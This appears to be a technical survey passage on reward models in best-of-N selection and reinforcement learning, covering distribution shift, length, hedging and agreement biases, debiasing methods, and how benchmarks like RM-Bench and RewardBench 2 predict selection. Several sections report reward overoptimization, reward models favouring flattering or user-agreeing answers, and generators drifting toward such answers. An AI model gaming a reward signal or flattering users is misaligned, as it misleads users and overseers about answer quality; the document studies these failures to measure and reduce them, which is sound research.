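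Zhao and colleagues used targeted training data to teach a judge to reject near-empty responses. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as incorrect. After training on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples, their 7-billion-parameter judge accepted almost none of the near-empty responses in tests, including types absent from the training data, and still agreed closely with human judgements of ordinary answers.

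A normal generator rarely writes a near-empty answer, so these figures are not error rates for best-of-N. They matter more when the generator sometimes stops early or reaches its length limit, because best-of-N can then select a single overrated fragment from many candidates.

### The shift that selection creates

Selection causes a distribution shift even if the generator, prompts and format match the training data. Held-out pairs contain mostly ordinary answers, whereas best-of-64 typically returns an answer with a score in the top few per cent.

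This shift grows with the number of candidates. In the earlier example, a flaw that appeared in one of every 500 answers barely affected accuracy on random pairs but spoiled most selections from 1,000 candidates. Collecting more data of the same kind would fix this slowly, because a developer would need about 50,000 answers to get 100 examples of the flaw. A new generator can make the problem worse if it produces flawed answers of this kind more often than the generator that supplied the training data.

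### Detecting unfamiliar answers without labels

Measuring how far an answer lies from the training data is one way to detect distribution shift without knowing which answers are correct. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, measures how far the answer's hidden state is from the average hidden state of the training answers, adjusting for how much those hidden states vary in each direction. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) treats such distances as measures of familiarity, not of confidence in an answer. They don't establish whether an answer is correct, because a correct proof by an unusual method may be far from the training data and a common misconception may be close to it.

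Another way to detect unfamiliar answers is to score them with several reward models, trained on different parts of the data or from different random starting points. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) treats a high standard deviation among the scores as a sign that an answer is unfamiliar. This only works if the models make different errors, because the standard deviation stays low when they all overrate an answer by the same amount.

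Disagreement between reward models' scores can also be meaningless, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Bradley–Terry training does not fix the average score for a prompt. Suppose one reward model scores two candidates 2 and 1, a second scores them 5 and 4, and a third scores them −1 and −2. The first candidate's scores range from −1 to 5, but all three models score it 1 point higher than the second candidate. Comparing the models' score differences between candidates for the same prompt avoids this problem.

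Xu and colleagues trained a model that takes two answers together and outputs a preference between them and an uncertainty, which increases with the pair's distance from the training pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a similar idea for single answers, in which the reward model outputs an upper and a lower bound for each score.

The model by Xu and colleagues had higher uncertainty on two unfamiliar benchmarks than on its own dataset, and its accuracy fell as its uncertainty rose. To test whether the uncertainty estimates were useful, they sent the most uncertain pairs to a stronger judge, DeepSeek-R1, and compared the results with those from sending it the same number of random pairs. RM-Bench, the second benchmark in the table, tests whether reward models detect subtle errors despite differences in style.

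| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9% | 87.5% | 89.2% |
| RewardBench | 42% | 89.1% | 91.6% |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 11% | 70.0% | 71.6% |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 77.1% | 81.9% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

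Choosing pairs by uncertainty was clearly better than choosing at random for finding ones the judge could correct. But on RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the judge still left accuracy 6 points below the judge's own, so many of the errors were in pairs with relatively low uncertainty.

Signals that an answer is unlike the training data can also contradict each other. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared generators trained with different limits on how far they could move from their starting point. Under stricter limits, their answers were closer to the reward model's training data, but reward models disagreed more about them. The paper suggests that the answers had become less varied and were concentrated in a region where the reward models happened to disagree.

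An operator can find out which signal works for a particular generator by labelling a sample of its candidates, including some of the highest-scoring ones. Without this check, a selection rule that penalises unfamiliar answers may also reject correct answers that the generator rarely writes.

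## Length, style and other surface features

A reward model can score an answer too highly even when the answer resembles those in its training data. Length, neat formatting and a confident tone often accompany good answers in that data, so the model can learn to add points for them. A writer can change these surface features without making the answer any more or less correct.

### How a surface feature enters the score

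Annotators may reward a feature directly, for instance by choosing the longer of two equally good answers. A feature may also be correlated with quality in the training pairs, as tidiness was in the earlier example. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that collecting more data does not remove such biases and may make their effects worse.

Suppose one of two equally good answers is 100 words longer, and annotators pick it 60% of the time. As in the earlier example of a 60% majority, the reward model learns a difference of about 0.4 points, which it adds for every 100 extra words. A wrong answer that is 300 words longer than a right one then gains 1.2 points, so it scores 0.2 higher even if the right answer is 1.0 points better on quality. With only 200 extra words, it would gain 0.8 points and score lower than the right answer.

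The average cost depends on ρ, the correlation between length and score among candidates for the same prompt. If scores are normally distributed and length has nothing to do with quality, removing length from the score multiplies the quality gained from best-of-N by

1/√(1 − ρ²).

The gain in quality from selection is m(N) times the covariance of quality and score, divided by the standard deviation of the score. If length is unrelated to quality, removing its effect from the score leaves the covariance unchanged and shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between length and score. This increases the gain by 0.5% at ρ = 0.1, 5% at ρ = 0.3 and 15% at ρ = 0.5, so a weak length bias reduces the gain only slightly on average. The bias does more harm if longer answers tend to be worse, but if they tend to be better, removing the effect of length can lower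 the gain.

### Why only comparisons within a prompt matter

Researchers often measure length bias by pooling answers to many prompts and correlating score with length. Selection compares only candidates for one prompt, and the two correlations can have opposite signs, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | Words | Score | Score after pooled correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 50 | 3 | 2.46 |
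| Factual question | 100 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Request for an essay | 400 | 7 | 2.68 |
| Request for an essay | 450 | 6 | 1.14 |

Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is 0.93, and the score rises by 1.08 points per 100 words. Yet for each prompt, the shorter answer scores 1 point higher. Subtracting 1.08 points per 100 words brings the pooled correlation to zero, so the correction passes a pooled test, but it makes the bias in selection worse by increasing the shorter answer's lead to 1.54 points.

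### Style against correctness in RM-Bench

Early work focused on length. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Prasann Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that length biases in reward models strongly affected the results of reinforcement learning, often more than other features did.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models prefer correct answers to wrong ones when the style of the answers varies. GPT-4o wrote most of the right and wrong answers to the 1,327 prompts, so a reward model could rarely succeed by recognising which answer came from a stronger model. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. A pair of right and wrong answers is easy if the right one has the more elaborate style and hard if the wrong one does.

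In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" is wrong but got 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) and *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) later tested other reward models on the benchmark. Random choice would score 50%.

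| Reward model | Source of the result | Easy | Same style | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | *RM-Bench* | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B | *RM-Bench* | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| FsfairX | Shinoda and colleagues | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Shinoda and colleagues | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | *BIASREDUCER* | – | – | 60.0% |

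The Skywork model in the first row had the best overall average in 2024, but it did worse than chance on hard pairs and scored 28.4% on hard mathematics pairs. Scores from different papers are not fully comparable. For example, FsfairX got 43.3% on hard pairs in the original paper and 49.8% in the later one. But within *BIASREDUCER*'s tests, the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model outscored all four older and larger models. DeepSeek-R1, discussed in the previous section, scored higher than any of these models.

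A rough calculation can separate the effects of correctness and style if we assume that score differences are normally distributed with the same spread in all three groups. For FsfairX, correctness then shifts the average difference by 0.70 standard deviations and the more elaborate style shifts it by 0.60. For the 70-billion-parameter INF model, the figures are 0.83 and 0.70. The larger model does better on hard pairs because correctness affects its scores more, even though style affects them at least as much as it affects FsfairX's.

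Hard pairs also differ in style much more than candidates from one generator usually do, so they exaggerate the style differences that matter for selection. In the chat category, the right answers average 40 tokens in the concise style and 423 in the Markdown style.

### Biases in recent reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tests five reward models for a wider range of biases. Three are from the Skywork-V2 series and one is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth is OpenAssistant's 2023 model, which is built on DeBERTa, an older language model.

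In one test for length bias, Llama 3.1 8B attempted each GSM8K problem 100 times, and one correct and one wrong solution were kept. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then lengthened the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer the long correct solution to the wrong one as often as it preferred the original correct solution to the wrong one.

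The researchers tested hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers to questions from four test sets. To test agreement, they added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt, using only questions whose answers the reward model had ranked correctly without the suggestion.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Verbose correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Agreement with a wrong suggestion |
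|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |

DeBERTa favoured longer solutions. It usually chose the correct solution when that solution was much longer than the incorrect one, but it could not tell them apart when their lengths were similar. The four newer models penalised length, probably because their developers had curated the training data to prevent a bias towards longer solutions. Some of the penalty may be justified, since a rewrite can introduce mistakes.

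Hedging lowered reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On multiple-choice versions of GSM8K problems, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it almost always preferred the direct one. Best-of-N with such a reward model can therefore return a direct wrong answer even when another candidate gives the correct answer with a hedge.

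The bias towards agreement also affects selection directly, because some candidate responses accept the user's suggestion while others correct it. The AllenAI model followed a wrong suggestion on 58% of the questions it otherwise ranked correctly, so a user's mistaken belief could reverse many selections.

Position bias appears when the prompt lists several options. The researchers moved the correct option between positions A and D and measured the standard deviation of accuracy, which ranged from 0.8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B on the general-knowledge test MMLU to 27.7 points for DeBERTa on GSM8K. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models generally scored the correct answer higher when it came first. If two candidates choose different options, the order in which the user listed them can therefore determine which candidate wins.

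Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models give higher rewards to text in the style of particular language models. They measured the probability each language model assigns to an answer, per byte of text, and subtracted the median for nine other models. The difference is high when the answer is more typical of that model than of the others. They correlated this difference with the reward over 4,800 answers.

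The average correlation, ignoring sign, was only about 0.1 for each reward model. The largest was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores and how typical the text was of Qwen2.5-7B. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, which may be partly because those answers were better. The correlations also pool many prompts. This bias probably affects selection most when candidates come from several generators, because answers from a single generator are similar in style.

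### Projecting a feature out of the hidden state

To remove such biases without retraining, Fein and colleagues edit the hidden state from which the final layer calculates the score. The correction for length has four steps:

1. Collect long and short correct answers to the same questions.
2. Record the reward model's hidden state at the last token of each answer.
3. Subtract the average state for short answers from the average for long ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents length.
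4. For every new answer, remove the part of the hidden state h that lies along p, then apply the final layer as usual.

If the final layer calculates the score as w·h + b, the corrected score is

score − (w·p)(p·h).

Here p·h is how strongly the answer shows the feature, and w·p is how much the final layer rewards each unit of it. If p·h measures length in hundreds of words and w·p is 0.4, the correction removes the 1.2 points that an answer gains from 300 extra words. If correct and wrong answers also differ along p, the correction removes some useful information as well.

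After the length correction, the AllenAI model preferred verbose correct solutions to wrong ones 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%. DeBERTa's rate fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which shows its apparent success had come from length. A similar correction for hedging cut each model's average accuracy loss from between 9 and 31 points to less than 2. The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and a statistical test ruled out a loss of 5 points or more.

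The method failed for agreement. On mathematics questions, the correction raised the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%. Correct suggestions fixed 96% of the model's own errors before the correction but only 28% after it. The direction for agreement evidently also carries information that the model needs.

Correcting too strongly can also remove useful information about confidence. Fein and colleagues labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence and tested whether reward models preferred higher labels on correct answers. For the AllenAI model, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness was 0.27. Removing half of the confidence signal raised the correlation to 0.33, but removing the whole signal lowered it to 0.10.

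### How much of the selection error comes from length

Fein and colleagues then tested the length correction in best-of-64. Llama 3.2 1B wrote 64 solutions to each GSM8K question. The researchers used 512 questions to find the length direction and 807 others to test the correction.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation with length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 | 32.8% | 36.4% |
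| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | 65.8% | 65.7% |
| Average | – | 62.1% | 62.8% |

All of the average gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models already had within-prompt correlations of at most 0.03 in absolute value, and for correlations that small the earlier formula predicts an improvement of less than 0.1%. These four had penalised verbose solutions in the controlled test, but those solutions were nearly three times as long as the others. The generator's ordinary solutions probably vary much less in length.

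Selection failed on 37.9% of questions before the correction for length, which lowered the failure rate by 0.7 percentage points, or about 2% of the failures. Length accounts for a somewhat larger share of the avoidable failures, because no reward model can select a correct solution when all 64 are wrong. Even so, most of the error on this task must come from something other than a simple preference for longer or shorter answers.

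Length may matter more for open-ended requests, where candidates vary more. On AlpacaEval, a set of such requests, a language model judge compared the answers selected with and without the correction. The corrected selections had an average length-adjusted win rate of 51.1%. Four reward models improved, but the AllenAI model got worse, with a win rate of 46.2%.

### Calibration against length

A simpler correction subtracts a fixed penalty from the score for each character. Zeyu Huang and colleagues proposed a more flexible calibration, which estimates the average score of answers of similar length and subtracts it from each answer's score. It can therefore correct a bias that rises with length up to a point and then levels off.

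The calibration pools answers to different prompts, which causes the problem in the four-answer example. On AlpacaEval, calibrating Fein and colleagues' five reward models reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average within prompts rose from 0.10 to 0.12. With best-of-64 selection on GSM8K, average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2% after calibration, and the AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points.

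Calibration can also replace a preference for elaborate answers with the opposite one. On RM-Bench, Shinoda and colleagues compared it with a penalty of 0.001 points per character:

| FsfairX | Easy | Same style | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

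Calibration raised accuracy on hard pairs by 30 points and lowered it on easy pairs by almost as much. A high score on hard pairs alone is therefore weak evidence that a correction has removed the bias.

### Training the score to ignore a feature

Developers can also try to prevent the bias during training. Wang and colleagues divide the training answers into groups by length and add a penalty when the groups have different score distributions:

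loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (sum of the differences between groups).

They measure each difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many smooth functions of the scores and is zero when the two distributions match. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

One version compares all answers, so if longer answers really are better on average, it suppresses that difference too. A second version avoids much of this problem by comparing chosen answers only with other chosen answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones. In both versions, matching distributions are necessary but not sufficient for a score that ignores length, because a bonus for length on some prompts could cancel out an equal penalty on others.

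To test the method on agreement, the researchers built a dataset in which the phrase "Yes, you are right" opened the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained generators by reinforcement learning against different reward models. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase for 93% of test prompts, compared with 63% for the first version of the penalty and 20% for the second.

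In a separate test, Wang and colleagues had reward models rank 50 answers per prompt. Models trained with a larger λ ranked shorter answers higher. This shows that the penalty changes the ranking, but not that the new top-ranked answers are better.

### Correcting several features at once

Two methods from 2026 address more than one feature. Shinoda and colleagues' method covers length, the number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. It uses 500 examples from RewardBench to find the neurons (individual values inside the network) whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature. When the reward model scores a new answer, the method replaces the activity of these neurons with their median values. It changes less than 2% of the neurons.

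The method largely avoided the trade-off between easy and hard pairs, but it barely changed the results. On RM-Bench, overall accuracy rose from 68.0% to 68.6% for a 2-billion-parameter reward model and fell from 71.3% to 71.2% for FsfairX. On RewardBench, it raised FsfairX's accuracy by only 0.1 points, whereas length calibration raised it by 3.4.

BiasReducer, the method of Liu, Miao and colleagues, edits only the final layer and chooses its corrections for each new dataset. It first identifies the directions in the hidden state that correspond to features such as length, formatting, confidence, hedging and agreement. For each feature, it picks the strongest edit that keeps the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a set limit. On a new dataset, it then selects features by how strongly they affect the scores and how much each edit would change them. This last step requires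 answers and scores but no preference labels.

Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy on hard RM-Bench pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%. The small Skywork-V2 model's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 66.9%. Overcorrection could also raise these scores, as it did with calibration, so the selection tests are more informative. When choosing among 16, 64 or 256 candidates, the edited version of one reward model selected less verbose and less flattering answers of similar quality, according to Claude Sonnet 5.

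### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues object that correcting for one feature can shift selection onto another. Max Lamparth and Daniel Fein co-wrote both this paper and *One Bias After Another*, so the objection applies to their own method.

Surface features tend to be correlated. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and the prompt, so a penalty on length could favour flattery.

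The argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose a score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a correction removes length. In a fixed test set, the three are uncorrelated. Two generators produce different mixtures:

- Generator A's answers are like the test set.
- With generator B, longer answers tend to be better (a correlation of 0.5) and less confident (−0.5).

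The winner's average for each feature is m(N) times the feature's covariance with the score, divided by the standard deviation of the score. For best-of-16, this gives:

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the test set ranked correctly by quality | 69.6% | 75.0% |
| Generator A: quality of the winner | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| Generator A: confidence of the winner | 1.02 | 1.25 |
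| Generator B: quality of the winner | 1.53 | 1.25 |
| Generator B: confidence of the winner | 0.51 | 1.25 |

With generator A, quality and confidence both rise because best-of-N has fewer features to select on. With generator B, confidence more than doubles but quality falls, because the length bonus had helped to find good answers. The improvement on the test set is the same for both generators.

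Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this for reinforcement learning. They construct four generators for which the same correction has different outcomes. It improves quality alone in the first, improves quality but changes another surface feature in the second, lowers quality and changes another feature in the third, and lowers quality alone in the fourth. Every statistic calculated on the fixed test set is identical in all four cases, even if the test set includes the true quality of each answer.

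The proof depends on test answers that come from a different distribution than the generator's own answers. An operator using best-of-N can avoid the problem by sampling candidates from the actual generator and examining the answers that best-of-N selects.

In a reinforcement learning experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B against the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

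| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The model also became worse at giving higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. Its multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not change, and its tendency to give in to users did not measurably change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

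The experiment does not show that the shift towards confidence caused the drop in accuracy. A model that learns to write less may also answer less accurately because it reasons less before answering. In best-of-N, the corrected reward model could likewise select more confident but less accurate candidates.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the corrected reward model by using it in best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two generators from different model families. They say researchers should then report changes in true quality and in other features, including at least length, confidence and agreement with users. This test can rule out a shift only among the features measured. None of the 30 published corrections that the paper surveys came with all the necessary evidence. For twelve of them, researchers had shown that quality improved after selection or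 training but had not reported changes in the other features.

The tests of BiasReducer, published a few months later, come close to this design. They used two generators, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, in both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Qwen's average quality rating was 4.53 out of 10 after reinforcement learning with the edited reward model, compared with 4.29 with the original, while Llama's was about the same with either. Both generators were less verbose and less flattering with the edited reward model. The main results do not include stated confidence, the feature that rose in the length-penalty experiment.

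## What benchmark accuracy predicts about selection

Most developers choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. The simplest benchmarks give the reward model a better and a worse answer and count how often the better one scores higher. Others include one right answer among several and count a success only if the right answer gets the top score. However, Lamparth and colleagues proved that a fixed test set can give identical results for helpful and harmful corrections.

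The most direct test is to run best-of-N with a real generator and measure the quality of the selected answers, but this takes a lot of computation. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500,000 scores to test one reward model on 500 mathematics problems. Researchers therefore run both a benchmark and best-of-N on a group of reward models and calculate how closely the benchmark results track the best-of-N results.

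### From pairs to selections

Suppose one of 64 candidates is correct and the reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly. Let F be the share of wrong answers that score below a given correct answer. Pairwise accuracy is the average of F over correct answers, here 90%. The chance that the correct answer outranks all 63 wrong ones is the average of F^63.

If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and correct answers score d points higher on average, the difference between a correct and a wrong score has a standard deviation of √2. Pairwise accuracy is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An accuracy of 90% requires d = 1.81. A correct answer with score x outranks a share Φ(x) of the wrong ones, so

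chance of the top score = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)^63 dx = 0.32,

where φ is the standard normal density. The highest of 63 wrong answers scores about 2.3 on average, well above the 1.81 of a typical correct answer.

All 63 comparisons involve the same correct answer, so their results depend on its score. If it scores 3, it beats all 63 wrong answers 92% of the time, but if it scores 1, it almost never does. Calculating the probability as 0.9^63, which is about 0.001, would wrongly treat the comparisons as independent.

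| Pairwise accuracy | Beats 3 wrong answers | Beats 15 | Beats 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47% | 19% | 7% |
| 80% | 61% | 32% | 15% |
| 90% | 78% | 53% | 32% |
| 95% | 88% | 70% | 50% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 81% |

The table covers hard questions, where only one of the 64 candidates is correct. If 19 were correct, a reward model with 90% pairwise accuracy would select one of them about 98% of the time.

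Without the assumption of normal scores, 90% pairwise accuracy barely constrains performance at large N. The chance that a correct answer beats 63 wrong ones could be anywhere from 0.9^63 (about 0.1%) to 90%. It is lowest if every correct answer outranks exactly 90% of the wrong ones, and highest if nine in ten correct answers outrank every wrong one and the tenth outranks none. The chance also depends on how accuracy varies between prompts. A reward model that is always right on half of the prompts and 80% accurate on the rest also averages 90%, but its chance of beating 63 wrong answers is 57% if scores on the harder half are normal.

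The normal conversion works well when there are only four candidates. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) has four answers in different styles for each of 1,097 requests, along with prompts that each call for one of the styles. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly and put the right answer first 49.2% of the time. The conversion predicts a top-choice rate of 47%, while cubing the pairwise accuracy gives 34%. Tulu-3 8B ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, for which the conversion predicts 38%, and it put the right answer first 39.3% of the time.

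### Agreement across prompts and within them

Developers often validate language model judges by correlating their scores with reference ratings over a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested whether this correlation predicts how well a judge selects among answers, using 5,000 chatbot prompts with four answers each. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, but picking the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

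Most of the agreement was about which prompts had good answers overall. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also gave the same score to both answers in two thirds of pairs, which left many choices to chance.

For normally distributed quality and error, the formula for best-of-N quality given earlier implies that the share of the possible gain equals the within-prompt correlation, whatever the value of N. Landesberg's results for five judges on a smaller sample come close to this:

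| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The rule fails when the reward model wrongly gives a few answers very high scores, as in the example of one overrated answer in 500. Four candidates are too few to reveal this problem.

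Easy comparisons can also inflate a benchmark score. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 67%, although its ability to choose among the original four answers did not change.

### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random choice would score 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. The last column gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first in the 2025 paper.

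| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | The solution is correct | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as appropriate | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It addresses the question asked | 98.4 |
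| Ties | 102 | Any of several answers is right | 81.2 |

The overall score is the plain average of the six domains, so the 160 instruction prompts count as much as the 495 focus prompts.

The Ties domain contains requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer outranks every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored right ones. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" therefore loses marks. In reinforcement learning, such a difference could make a generator's answers needlessly less varied, but in best-of-N it does no harm as long as the top answer is right.

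Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The prompts are harder, but much of the drop probably comes from having to choose among four answers instead of two. One reward model that Malik and colleagues trained scored 88.9% on the original. If the scores it gives to answers are normally distributed, that accuracy corresponds to 76% with four answers. The model scored 72.6% on RewardBench 2.

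To check whether RewardBench 2 predicts selection, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets. These covered mathematics, code, factual questions, instruction following, difficult reasoning and open-ended requests. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Of the benchmark's domains, Factuality was the most predictive overall, and mathematics was especially predictive for the mathematics and code test sets. Focus and Ties were less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven test sets directly measures those skills.

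Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a weak generator. When they tried stronger ones, too many of the 16 answers were correct, which left little room for reward models to differ. The figure of 0.87 therefore applies to a generator whose answers vary a lot in quality, and the benchmark may be less useful for choosing between reward models when the generator is strong.

### Why reinforcement learning gave a different ranking

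Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their reward models to train a generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The generator averaged 54.1 before this training. The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with similar prompts in both kinds of training | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
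| Two built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built on Tulu, trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting answers, but they barely improved the generator in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for reinforcement learning should have the same lineage as the generator. Lineage here includes the later stages of training, since the Tulu and Llama Instruct models were both trained from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Among the nine well-matched reward models, a higher benchmark score made almost no difference to the result of PPO.

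The experiment doesn't establish why lineage matters. One likely factor is that reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-16, changes the answers the generator writes, and can shift them toward answers that the reward model scores unreliably. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy measured on other models' answers can be misleading for the generator being trained. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the score differences, not just on the ranking.

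*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that pairwise accuracy was more closely related to best-of-N results than to PPO results. Even so, reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different results.

### Judging benchmarks by the overoptimization they predict

Kim and colleagues compared 16 ways of building a mathematics benchmark. For each of 14 reward models, they first measured how far its scores diverged from true quality as selection became stronger. They plotted the reward model's score and the true quality of the selected answer against the square root of the KL divergence, with up to 1,024 candidates, and calculated

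γ = area between the two curves / area under the curve for true quality.

A γ of zero means the curves coincide. The researchers then calculated r², the share of the variation in γ that each benchmark design explained. The table shows six of the designs, with accuracy as the measure of true quality. A reward model succeeds on an item only if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | r², MetaMath-Mistral-7B | r², Llama 3 8B |
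|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three stylistic versions of one answer | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from random models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
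| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row is the design of the original RewardBench's mathematics section, where accuracy predicted almost nothing about selection. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, so a reward model could do well or badly on those pairs because of length alone. Wrong answers from different models contain different mistakes, while three versions of one wrong answer all contain the same one. With answers from different models, the right answer has to score higher than all the wrong ones, as it does in best-of-N.

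γ also predicted the accuracy of best-of-64 well, but this is partly built in, because Kim and colleagues calculated γ from best-of-N results on one of the same problem sets. The better evidence is that it also predicted accuracy on a second set, taken from the Chinese college entrance exam.

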